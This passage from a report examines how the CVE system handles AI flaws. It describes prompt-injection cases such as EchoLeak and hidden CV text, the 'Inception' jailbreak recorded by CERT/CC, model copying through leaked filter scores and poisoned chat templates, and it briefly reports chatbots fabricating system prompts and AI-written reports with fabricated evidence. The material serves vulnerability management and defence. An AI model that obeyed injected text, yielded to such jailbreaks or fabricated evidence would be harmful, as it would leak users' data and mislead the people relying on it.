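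It doesn't contradict the 2024 workshop, because "most" allows for some vulnerabilities in models. But the minutes give no example of a flaw that would be placed in a model under the playbook, so they would be of little help to a developer with a new jailbreak report.

Members asked for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, which people might confuse in AI. In the email assistant example, prompt injection is the weakness, a general type of error that many products share. The line of white text in the stranger's email is the exploit. The vulnerability is that this particular assistant acts on such text and sends the invoices. A researcher who requests a separate CVE ID for every prompt that works on a chatbot may be requesting IDs for exploits rather than vulnerabilities.

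The Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members encouraged the group to work with a forum for product security incident response teams, which handle vulnerability reports inside companies. They also supported a related proposal to put case studies with examples from CNAs on the CVE website, which would have provided what the Raleigh notes lacked. They planned to discuss the proposal at a workshop later that month.

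The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) record no session on the playbook. The workshop, on 22 and 23 October, dealt mainly with the quality of CVE Records, including severity scores, product identifiers and broken links. In its review, the CVE Board listed AI-related vulnerabilities among the subjects needing deeper coverage next time. At another meeting, Board members mentioned vulnerabilities in cloud and AI services, misconfigurations and insecure defaults as topics that might need "future consideration within the CVE framework". The CNA rules have covered cloud and AI services since August 2024, so members evidently still thought something was missing.

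The security company Zafran wrote on its blog that, under the group's test, a prompt injection could qualify if it exposed personal data but generally not if it only evaded detection. This is hard to confirm without the playbook, since the test doesn't appear in the October 2024 workshop notes or in the Board's records of the group's reports in August and December 2024 and January and October 2025.

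The account is still plausible, because a CNA could reach the same result from the rules. If a job applicant hid text in a CV that got past a recruiter's filter and made an AI assistant write a flattering summary, the flaw would probably fail the reported test. It would probably pass if the hidden text made the assistant send the applicant everyone else's CVs. The flattering summary might still qualify for a CVE ID if the recruiter's product had a security policy against outsiders influencing its rankings. The reported test doesn't address such policies.

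### Attention to bugs that AI finds

On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held a four-hour online forum on "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery", the use of AI tools to find bugs in any kind of software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The organisers wanted to hear where the system was under pressure and said they were not there to announce a policy.

The pressure came mostly from the number of reports. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. Many were duplicates or false alarms, and some described flaws with no security impact in polished, convincing prose. Participants also found AI useful for drafting records and reproducing bugs, but for many teams this did not make up for the extra work. In the live poll that collected these answers, 49% of participants worked on receiving and checking reports and 44%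 on assigning or publishing CVE IDs, so the results are good evidence of strain in those jobs but weaker evidence about CVE users as a whole.

Jerry Gamblin and Ben Edwards of Empirical Security, a security data company, were not alarmed. Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities and that a longer list doesn't mean the situation is out of control. Edwards saw signs that CNAs had recently published more, but pointed out that a bug found by AI still needs human review before it becomes a CVE Record.

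Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort were receiving bugs that AI tools had found in abandoned projects and in components with no obvious CNA, and that his colleagues sometimes had to make decisions with incomplete technical information. Any model flaw that reached these CNAs after a developer's refusal would join a growing queue of ordinary bugs.

Flaws in AI systems themselves came up only briefly, in survey comments about prompt attacks, data leaks and immature AI libraries. None of the forum's follow-up actions specifically addressed them. Galinkin, who had presented the AI working group's progress in 2024, spoke this time about the quality of reports written with AI. Some contained fabricated evidence or exaggerated a bug's severity. He said that models scored severity better when they assessed each part of CVSS separately.

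Officials also talked mainly about volume in August. In Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response and coordination branch, said that the CVE Program "will find a way to scale". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reported that CISA wanted AI companies to take a larger part in the Program, and quoted a comment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a potential CNA because it had identified vulnerabilities.

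The CVE Program has drawn up terms for this kind of role. Its undated *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for "flagship AI organizations" that want to become researcher CNAs, which assign IDs to vulnerabilities they find in other people's products. The stated reason is that these companies may find bugs at a "scale, speed, and breadth" that existing CNA processes were not designed to handle. The document names no participants.

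Suppose an AI company in the pilot finds a bug in a video player. It first checks whether the player's supplier is a CNA or appears on the Program's partner list under another CNA. If so, the AI company must not assign an ID. If the player's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless the CNA's terms are too restrictive. Otherwise, the AI company contacts the supplier and explains that the supplier can get an ID from any CNA. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company can do so itself.

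Participants must also supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate the finding, identify the type of weakness and, where feasible, propose a fix. They should not assign an ID if an attack is possible only in an unsupported setup or one with no meaningful practical relevance to security. These conditions address many of the complaints from the forum. The pilot runs for six months, after which the Program will review it and may continue, change or end it.

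The pilot does not change whether model flaws qualify for CVE IDs, because its terms add to the CNA rules without replacing them. An AI company that found a jailbreak in a rival's chatbot would still have to show a security impact. Even then, the company could not assign the ID if the rival was a CNA for its own products. If the rival was not a CNA, the company would have to identify the chatbot by a repository or download, which works for a downloadable model but not for one available only on its developer's website.

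The terms are less clear about whether the pilot covers a participant's own models. One sentence describes the pilot's research focus as "frontier labs' products and applications" that many people use, which could include the labs' own AI systems. But the requirements to contact suppliers and to stay out of other CNAs' scope make sense mainly for other companies' software. An AI company can already assign CVE IDs to flaws in its own models by becoming a CNA for its own products.

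Neither the pilot terms nor the forum notes mention the AI working group's playbook, so they don't show whether the Program set it aside because of the large number of AI-found bugs.

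## Which AI flaws have been given identifiers?

Most AI-related entries on the CVE List describe ordinary bugs in the software around a model. A smaller number cover attacks that work through the model, mainly prompt injection, but the ones examined below list an application as the affected product. The entry closest to a flaw in a trained model dates from 2020 and concerns a spam filter. At least two jailbreaks also have a public identifier, but from the CERT Coordination Center, which runs its own numbering scheme alongside CVE.

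### How many CVE Records concern AI?

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: Non-AI, AI Supply Chain and Adversarial AI. The supply chain group covers traditional vulnerabilities in software used to build and run AI, such as a memory error in a machine-learning library. The adversarial group covers direct attacks on AI, and Maugeri matched its records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of such attacks. AI agents did the sorting in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent proposes a label and another checks it for mistakes.

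About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of the whole set, or about 1,340) were supply chain bugs. The other 0.52%, about 670 records, involved adversarial AI. Adversarial AI records became more common from 2024, but some kinds of attack in the NIST taxonomy were still underrepresented.

These percentages are so small that even a low error rate in the classifier could change them a lot. If it wrongly labelled one ordinary record in 200 as adversarial AI, it would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the group contains. It could also miss real cases, because many CVE descriptions are only a sentence long and don't explain how an attack works. Maugeri recommended that future studies also use the full security advisories and more advanced language models. The figures are a rough guide, but AI-related records are a small part of the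 list, and adversarial records are an even smaller part.

Other counts vary widely. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, found 2,130 AI-related CVE Records in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* puts this at 4.42% of all records published that year. Expel, another security company, was tracking more than 1,250 records in 2026. By contrast, Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found four in 2024 and 13 in the part of 2025 it covered.

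| Count | Period | AI-related CVE Records | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | 2021–2025 | About 2,000 | Records that AI agents judged relevant to AI |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | 2,130 | "AI-related" records, including AI agents and the servers that connect them to tools |
| Expel | Up to 2026 | Over 1,250 | Records for about 50 AI vendors and products |
| Fluency Security | 2024 and part of 2025 | 4, then 13 | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations |

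The counts differ mainly because they use different definitions of "AI-related". Growth cannot explain the gap, since Girnus and colleagues found more records in one year than Maugeri found in almost five. Expel starts from a list of products, so a missing password check in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, counts as an AI vulnerability. Fluency Security wanted to exclude such flaws when they were only loosely connected to AI. It criticised the security company Wallarm, which reported over 400 AI vulnerabilities in 2024, for including almost anything near an application programming interface (API), which programs use to exchange requests.

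Broad and narrow definitions of an AI flaw are both hard to apply consistently. Fluency Security's list for 2025 includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting PC motherboards, but omits a February 2025 GitLab record explicitly about prompt injection. Expel's entries for LiteLLM, a gateway for calling many different models, include malicious code embedded in Trivy, a security scanner. Expel also gives two totals for the programming framework LangChain, 82 in its summary table and 55 in its discussion.

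The broad counts are weak evidence of whether CVE accepts flaws in models. Even Maugeri's adversarial group is too broad, since a record can describe an attack through a model but attribute the flaw to the application. A company that runs AI software still has good reason to prefer the broad counts, because an attacker who gets in through a missing password check can do as much damage as one who uses a clever prompt.

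### What the AI records describe

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories about packages that use or support large language models. The advisories cited 99 types of weakness from the CWE list. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. In all three, a program runs instructions that an attacker has placed in what should have been plain data.

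One advisory describes a bug in spacy-llm, a library that adds language models to a text-processing toolkit. An attacker who can supply a template for the library to fill in can make it run arbitrary code, a kind of bug web developers have dealt with for years. The study found no distinct weakness in how programmers implement LLM software. This may partly reflect its sample, because advisories about packages describe mistakes in packages, and the people who write them choose from a list of weaknesses designed mostly for ordinary code.

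*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports that most vulnerabilities in the LLM ecosystem are conventional, but it separates out 230 "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, whose mechanisms are specific to language models. Their mix of weakness types differed significantly from that of other LLM software. They were also critical more often, by an average of 28.8% compared with the wider LLM ecosystem and 35.1% compared with conventional software.

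The two studies are compatible. A language model can turn an attacker's text into a database query, which an application then runs without checking. Running unchecked queries is an old mistake, but here the attacker exploits it through the model. This may also help explain the severity, since an attacker can do more with a model that can run commands or read private files than with one that only chats.

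CVE Records cover only a small part of what developers discuss about AI security. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE ID. The problems fell into four themes, which included models and data as well as software and external tools. The percentage can't be applied to AI vulnerabilities themselves, because many people may discuss the same bug and a question about security need not describe a vulnerability. But it does suggest that anyone who studies AI security only through CVE will miss most of these discussions.

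### A copied spam filter

In 2023, the CVE Board used CVE-2019-20634 as an example of a machine-learning vulnerability. The entry concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' mail and wrote scores from its filter into email headers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*, an attacker could collect enough of these scores to build a copy of the machine-learning classifier. By studying the copy, the attacker could work out what kind of email received a favourable score and write malicious messages to match.

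MITRE assigned the ID and published it in March 2020. The record's vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a". Proofpoint appears only in the free-text description, which lists everything up to 8 September 2019 as affected. A person can easily understand this, but software that checks the product field won't find a product name. Current CNA rules require a record to identify at least one affected product.

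The severity score is a low 3.7 out of 10. It reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability. The score therefore covers what an attacker could learn about the classifier, but not the malicious email that might reach someone's inbox as a result.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) offered customers clarifications and mitigations. It identified the copied engine as MLX, a spam detector that customers commonly used with another scoring service, so an attacker who copied only MLX might have had an incomplete picture of how the product made decisions. The CVE Record links to Proofpoint's response but lists no corrected version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a service that collects vulnerability data, lists no vendor solution or workaround, so readers have to follow the link to learn about Proofpoint's mitigations.

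The weakness type also fits awkwardly. NIST's analysts filed the flaw under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", a general category for programs that compare two things wrongly (NVD, *CVE-2019-20634*, 2020). Someone searching for attacks that copy a model would be unlikely to look there, though the page does link to a case study in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

The Proofpoint record shows that a CVE ID can cover an attack on a trained model, but it is weak support for assigning CVE IDs to jailbreaks. Under the current rules, getting a message past an imperfect spam filter would not normally count as a vulnerability. The stronger argument for an ID would be that the product revealed scores an attacker could use to copy its model. Proofpoint could in principle stop revealing those scores without retraining anything, but a developer may have no similar way to stop a jailbreak.

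### Prompt injection records

CVE-2025-32711, which security researchers at Aim Labs named EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send text that Copilot would later treat as instructions, causing it to reveal information from the victim's files. The attack needed no action by the victim, according to Microsoft's severity assessment.

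GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the official record, in which Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection". The record lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product, with a dash instead of a version number and the tag for exclusively hosted services. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page from a security scanner company, notes that Microsoft has addressed the vulnerability. Customers had no version to install or check.

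Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, but NVD analysts gave it 7.5. Both judged the loss of confidentiality to be high. Microsoft also counted a small effect on integrity and treated the attack as reaching beyond the vulnerable component, which raises the score. NVD did neither. The scores depend partly on where one draws the boundary around an assistant that can read its user's mail.

Microsoft has since assigned CVE IDs to similar flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an information leak, scored 8.2, in the Copilot chat product BizChat. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers another leak in the hosted Copilot service, which Microsoft disclosed that October. Its title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", is identical to EchoLeak's. Without the CVE IDs, people would struggle to tell whether they were discussing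 the same flaw. Preventing that confusion was CVE's original purpose, and the IDs do so here even though there is nothing to patch.

CVE-2025-53773 affects software that users install. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022, Microsoft's programming environment, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. The official description calls the flaw command injection and doesn't mention prompts. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, explains that an attacker could trigger it through prompt injection and then run code on the programmer's computer. The entry credits Johann Rehberger and others with finding it. Maugeri's classifier could easily have misclassified this as an ordinary bug if it had only the official description.

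*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collects records filed under the CWE entry for prompt injection. One is CVE-2024-3303, the GitLab flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme. GitLab reserved the ID in April 2024 and published it ten months later with three corrected versions.

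| CVE ID | Affected product | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft repaired the hosted service |
| CVE-2025-53773 | Visual Studio 2022 | Version 17.14.12 |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab Enterprise Edition | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| CVE-2025-36730 | Windsurf 1.10.7 | None listed |
| CVE-2025-10875 | Salesforce Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder | Version 1.11.6 |
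| CVE-2025-64318 | Salesforce Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder | Version 1.12.1 |
| CVE-2025-64320 | Salesforce Agentforce Vibes Extension | Version 3.2.0 |

These records are much closer to Log4Shell than to a jailbreak. Each lists a product from an identifiable vendor, and nearly all have a fix. A vendor can stop a particular leak by releasing a version that limits what the assistant may read or do, even if the underlying model gets no better at telling instructions from data. This seems to be enough for a CVE Record.

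### Does any record name a model?

Among the prompt injection cases, the record for Windsurf, an AI code editor, comes closest to treating a model as the affected product. An attacker could put instructions in a file name, which the editor would add to the user's prompt and follow. According to the description, the flaw occurs in "Write mode using SWE-1 model", but the record lists the affected product as Windsurf version 1.10.7 and mentions the model only as part of the conditions. The security company Tenable assigned the ID, so this was not simply a vendor's decision about how to describe its own product.

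Other records can appear to concern a model when the flaw is in the software that runs it. The title of CVE-2024-11392, which appears in Expel's analysis, includes MobileViTV2, a family of image-recognition models. The flaw is unsafe deserialisation in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Version 4.48.0 of the library fixes it, and users can keep using the same kind of model after updating.

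Expel was also tracking 50 CVE Records associated with Anthropic's Claude models. It found that the exposure was "entirely in the agentic tooling layer", meaning the software that lets a model run commands, read files and connect to other services. New versions of Claude Code, a programming tool, fix the flaws in the three records Expel considered most urgent. Describing the 50 records as flaws in the Claude models themselves would therefore be misleading.

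None of these records names a model's weights or its refusal behaviour as the affected product. A full search of the CVE List might still find one that does, particularly among the hundreds of records that Maugeri classed as adversarial AI. Researchers may not have requested identifiers for such flaws, and a CNA's refusal leaves no public record, so the lack of a well-known example is not evidence that CNAs have rejected many requests.

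*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper proposing a system for reporting AI flaws, more cautiously claims that MITRE recognises some machine-learning CVEs but that many cases have no precedent. Precedent matters because CNAs have to apply general rules to unfamiliar reports. A CNA that receives a prompt injection report can look at how GitLab or Microsoft handled one, but for a jailbreak it has no obvious record to follow, only the CVE Program's statement that a policy violation could qualify.

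Ordinary software offers a better precedent for a backdoored model. The Trivy record in Expel's list, CVE-2026-33634, covers malicious code in particular releases of a security scanner and of two tools for installing and running it. A record for tampered weights could take the same form.

### A number for a jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a vulnerability coordination body at Carnegie Mellon University, has published an identifier for two jailbreaks. Its Vulnerability Notes have numbers beginning with VU#. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) explains that these notes, like CVE Records, usually concern particular products. But some describe several CVE IDs together, and others cover vulnerabilities outside CVE's scope.

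In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* under the identifier VU#667211. One technique, called "Inception", places a fictional scenario inside another until the model stops applying its safety rules. It worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The other technique, which begins by asking a model how it should not answer a request, worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

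CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that attackers could use them to get instructions about weapons, drugs, phishing or malware. It also suggested that attackers could use a legitimate AI service as a proxy to hide malicious activity.

The note gives a single public reference for jailbreaks that the CVE rules would probably split into separate records. Chatbots from different companies do not share code the way applications containing Log4j do, so even a CNA that accepted these jailbreaks as vulnerabilities might have needed a separate CVE ID for each service. With two techniques, that could have meant as many as 15 records from several CNAs, any of which could have declined. CERT/CC had to write only one description and could state in it that the problem affected several companies' products.

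CERT/CC also recorded how each company responded. It notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025, about seven weeks before publication. The note has a section for each vendor, with its notification date, a status for each jailbreak and space for a statement. A CVE Record can list many affected products, but it doesn't normally show when someone contacted each vendor or how the vendor replied.

DeepSeek is the only company whose statement appears. The report had apparently included an example in which its chatbot seemed to reveal internal parameters and its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability". A CNA would draw much the same distinction under the CVE rules. If the chatbot had revealed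 a real system prompt, DeepSeek would have found it harder to deny a loss of confidentiality.

The note's entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X all have the status "Unknown" and no statement. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry. DeepSeek's entry marks it as "Not Affected" by Inception, even though the description lists it among the affected vendors. According to the note, various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but it doesn't identify which ones had made changes.

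The note has no model versions, repair dates or test that someone could repeat safely, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular chatbot is still vulnerable. Its number is useful for referring to the two techniques, and the note is evidence that a coordinator had warned the companies about them, but both are much less useful for deciding what to do next. A CVE Record with a dash for its version number would share some of these problems, though the CNA would at least have had to decide that a specific product was affected.

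In 2020, CERT/CC had assigned a broader identifier, VU#425163, to adversarial examples as a class. It applies to machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The flaw lies in a way of building models rather than in one product, so no single patch could fix it. In CVE terms, this is closer to a weakness than a vulnerability.

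CERT/CC, which wrote both notes, has more freedom than a CNA. CISA sponsors CERT/CC's notes as well as the CVE Program, so the US government was already supporting public identifiers for flaws of this kind. A VU# number may be enough for someone who wants only a stable name and a warning to vendors, but it won't be enough for a security team that needs to match the flaw to a list of installed products.

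### Other vulnerability databases

The NVD includes only flaws with CVE Records, so a jailbreak without a CVE ID does not appear in it. The other general databases use their own identifiers but take many of their entries from CVE. For example, the European Union's vulnerability database lists the Proofpoint flaw as EUVD-2019-11173, with the same description as the CVE Record.

GCVE, a numbering system that CIRCL started in Europe, lists EchoLeak as GCVE-0-2025-32711, where the prefix "GCVE-0" marks an identifier that comes from CVE. GCVE also lets participating organisations issue numbers under their own policies, so one of them could number a jailbreak without the CVE Program's approval. The Copilot entries are copies of CVE Records, so they don't show whether any organisation has done this.

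GitHub's advisories have identifiers beginning with GHSA, and the maintainers of an AI library or tool can publish one without requesting a CVE ID. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities that Google started, collects these and other projects' advisories in a common format. Both databases are organised mainly around software packages and their versions, so they are less suitable for a flaw in a hosted chatbot. The advisories in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* fit this structure because they concern mistakes in packages that a developer can update.

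Other databases may copy CVE or be more flexible about who can issue a number, but most are still designed for flaws in a product with a range of versions, so they aren't a ready-made alternative for model-level flaws. Registries designed for AI flaws have tried to avoid this limitation.

For flaws with CVE IDs, the more immediate problem is data quality. Since April 2026, NIST has used narrower criteria, including known exploitation, to decide which records to add data to. Some AI records clearly meet these criteria. For example, CISA added CVE-2026-33017, a code injection flaw in Langflow, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March 2026.

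Most will have to qualify in another way. Expel found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2% of the AI-related records it tracked, and that evidence included public demonstrations and predictions as well as actual attacks. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot may still receive NIST's attention because the product has federal customers. Flaws in small open-source AI tools, which make up most of the ten products Expel examined in detail, are less likely to receive it, and the tools' maintainers may have little time to supply severity scores and product data themselves.

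Missing data makes it harder for a company to tell whether a vulnerability affects it. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE Program's July 2026 forum that incomplete product identifiers cause false alarms and force people to check records by hand. Scanners already cover AI products unevenly. Expel checked whether three major vendors' scanners could detect the most important vulnerabilities in each of the ten products it studied. Coverage was complete for Langflow and for Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, but only 44% for Claude and 22% for Hugging Face.

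CISA can fill some of the gaps. It added severity scores to the three Salesforce records, which Salesforce had published without any, but a score does not correct other mistakes in a record. Salesforce's description of CVE-2025-64318 lists every version of Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder before 1.12.1 as vulnerable, while the machine-readable product list stops at 1.11.6. A scanner that relied on that list would fail to flag version 1.12.0 as vulnerable.

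## Does the vulnerability lie in the model or in the application around it?

Where the vulnerability lies depends on the attack. If an assistant leaks a user's mail, its maker can usually stop the leak without changing the model, so a CVE Record can sensibly name the assistant. If someone has planted a backdoor in the weights, the fault is in the model. NVIDIA has published a detailed case against assigning CVE IDs to models, but it allows an exception for backdoors. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the model fails at something its developer trained it to do, but people disagree about whether that failure is a security problem.

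### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

The AI chipmaker NVIDIA also publishes models and the frameworks that run them. It assigns CVE IDs for its own products, so it would have to handle some of the requests if models began to receive IDs. In September 2025, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* described a model as a mathematical system stored in a file, which a framework loads and an application uses. On this view, exploitable flaws are in the surrounding code.

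According to NVIDIA, most CVE IDs proposed for models describe one of three things. Some are ordinary bugs in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as insecure handling of user sessions. Others are supply chain problems, such as tampered weights, poisoned datasets or a compromised repository, which NVIDIA would rather track with supply chain security measures. The rest are statistical behaviours that NVIDIA expects application designers to allow for, such as memorising some training data, learning biases and giving wrong outputs for some altered inputs.

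For any proposed ID, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to copy it, probe it for training data or trick it, so an ID would only restate a general fact about machine learning.

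NVIDIA compares these attacks to blind SQL injection to explain why the application is at fault. If a web application pastes a visitor's text directly into a query written in SQL, a database language, the visitor can rewrite the query. In the blind version, the attacker never sees the stored data but can work it out by asking many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a password begins with A, and observing how the page behaves. The database processes every query correctly, so the flaw is in the application that let the attacker write the queries.

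NVIDIA applies this reasoning to each main type of attack.

| Attack | Cause, according to NVIDIA | Where any CVE ID would belong |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's weights or behaviour | Unlimited queries, or outputs that reveal too much, such as raw scores | The application or service |
| Finding out what was in the training data | Normal model behaviour that the system fails to guard | The application or service |
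| Adversarial inputs, including jailbreaks | An application that fails to detect or limit hostile queries | The application |
| Model files that run malicious code when opened | An unsafe file format or loading program | The framework |
| Poisoned training data that plants a backdoor | An attacker who changed what the model learned | Possibly the model |

The case for locating the vulnerability in the software around the model is most convincing for malicious model files. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) covers a flaw in NeMo, an NVIDIA framework, that let an attacker inject code through a model file. NVIDIA assigned the ID to NeMo versions before 2.3.2. Updating NeMo protects users from every file that exploits the flaw, whereas an ID for one malicious file would not cover others.

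A flaw in the software around a model can also let attackers tamper with the model. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* describes how researchers from the security company Oasis got access to the model behind NemoClaw, NVIDIA software for running AI agents. They changed the template that formats messages for the model, and their instructions persisted in later conversations. This changed the model's behaviour, but the flaw was in the software that let outsiders reach the model, and NVIDIA repaired that software.

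### AI as software

In August 2023, Lai and Spring, two officials at CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, argued that AI is a type of software and that its makers should adopt the security practices already used for other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, they wrote that the AI engineering community "must institute" identifiers such as CVE IDs. They also wanted makers to include models, and the data behind them, in software bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components.

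The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Lai and Spring never said that a CVE Record should name a model's weights as the affected product. They accepted that fooling a model with crafted input differs in practice from exploiting ordinary software that fails to check its input, even if the idea is similar. They also gave problems specific to AI a lower priority until the rest of the system was secure, because an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the computer that runs it. Spring kept to this approach in *AI Red Teaming*, a later CISA post written with Bawa, which treats staged attacks on an AI system as a form of software testing.

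NVIDIA and CISA differ mainly over what a model is. NVIDIA treats it as something an application uses, much like a database. CISA treats it as a component that belongs in an inventory, and once a component has a name and a version, people can record a vulnerability against it.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, a 2020 workshop paper by Spring and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, describes two thought experiments. In the first, a CNA gives a CVE ID to gradient descent, the training method that CERT/CC had already covered under VU#425163. MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files, is a precedent. It has a CVE ID because attackers can produce two files with the same fingerprint. Spring and his colleagues concluded that the CNA rules of the time also supported a single ID for gradient descent, since nobody knew a secure way to train a model with it.

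This would have had odd results. No one is responsible for gradient descent the way a standards body is responsible for MD5, and the flaw would have scored 10.0 on CVSS because the reasonable worst case included a car crash. Several people at CERT/CC thought the flaw belonged in a list of general weaknesses.

The second experiment gives CVE IDs to trained models, which the paper calls "fairly clearly" products. A published model has a version and may stay in use for years. In the example, a pattern printed on a T-shirt hid the wearer from two popular models for detecting people in images. An ID for gradient descent could include only general advice, but one for these two models and this pattern could include specific defences, such as infrared cameras or a rule that everyone on site wear a uniform.

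This approach also had drawbacks. In 2020, an attacker could fool any trained model whose defences they knew, so every release would have had an open CVE ID. Spring and his colleagues didn't think this was necessarily bad, because it would make people think carefully before relying on a model for security. But a warning attached to every model can't help anyone choose between them, which is the point of NVIDIA's second question. Researchers might also stop sharing models if they saw an ID as a mark against their work. The paper made no firm recommendation.

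It did find one possible real case, CVE-2019-8760, which concerns Apple's face-recognition software, Face ID. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Because Apple repaired the models, this is a closer precedent for a flaw in trained weights than the Proofpoint record. It also shows that a flaw can be in a model while the CVE ID is assigned to the product that contains it. Which one the record named didn't matter much here because Apple made both, but the choice affects who has to act when one company trains the model and another builds the application.

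### Does a jailbroken model work as designed?

It makes more sense to ask whether a product did what its developer intended than whether it followed its code or parameters. NVIDIA is right that a model under this kind of attack "applies its parameters as trained", but every program does what its code tells it to do. Log4j contacted outside servers because its maintainers had accepted that feature, which led to the Log4Shell vulnerability.

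The answer depends on how the model was trained. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, has no refusals for an attacker to bypass. If it continues a recipe for poison, it is doing what its developer built it to do, and NVIDIA's description fits. If the developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, refusing becomes part of its intended function, and that behavior is stored in the weights. A jailbreak makes this function fail, even if a filter in the application could have caught the request.

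Under NVIDIA's first question, the failure must also violate a security property. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability but omits the clause about violating "an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak report would have to rely on that clause, and a CNA could still dismiss the model's refusals as an imperfect defence. A jailbreak can therefore be a real failure of the model without deserving a CVE ID.

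NVIDIA's account is weaker for leaked training data. NVIDIA recommends that the surrounding system apply differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. Developers normally apply differential privacy while training a model, and a company that downloads the finished weights can't add it.

Suppose a model recites a particular patient's medical record when someone asks in the right way. Confidentiality is a security property. The leak is also specific, because although all models memorise something, a model trained on other data couldn't reveal that record. The answer to both of NVIDIA's questions could then be yes, especially if the developer can release a new version trained without the record.

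Ordinary vulnerabilities aren't unique in kind either. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* points out that two web browsers with the same type of memory error get separate CVE IDs. Each browser has its own faulty code, which its maker can fix separately. So the more useful part of NVIDIA's second question is whether an ID would help anyone identify and fix the problem.

Models differ in ways that matter to buyers. In undated advice to companies, NVIDIA recommends testing a model for jailbreak resistance, prompt injection and data leakage, in addition to the usual software checks. These tests would be of little use if every model were equally weak. But a poor test result is much less specific than a faulty line of code, so it doesn't follow that every poor result should get a vulnerability ID.

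### Where the SQL comparison fails

Parameterised queries are a complete remedy for SQL injection. They keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. If an application doesn't use them, the fault is clearly in the application.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that language models offer no equivalent, because they only predict the next piece of text and nothing in them enforces the separation that parameterised queries provide. A filter that blocks known attack phrases won't solve this, because attackers can rephrase them endlessly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the post in December 2025, less than three months after NVIDIA's. He doesn't mention NVIDIA, but he calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, and he thinks there may never be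 a complete fix for prompt injection.

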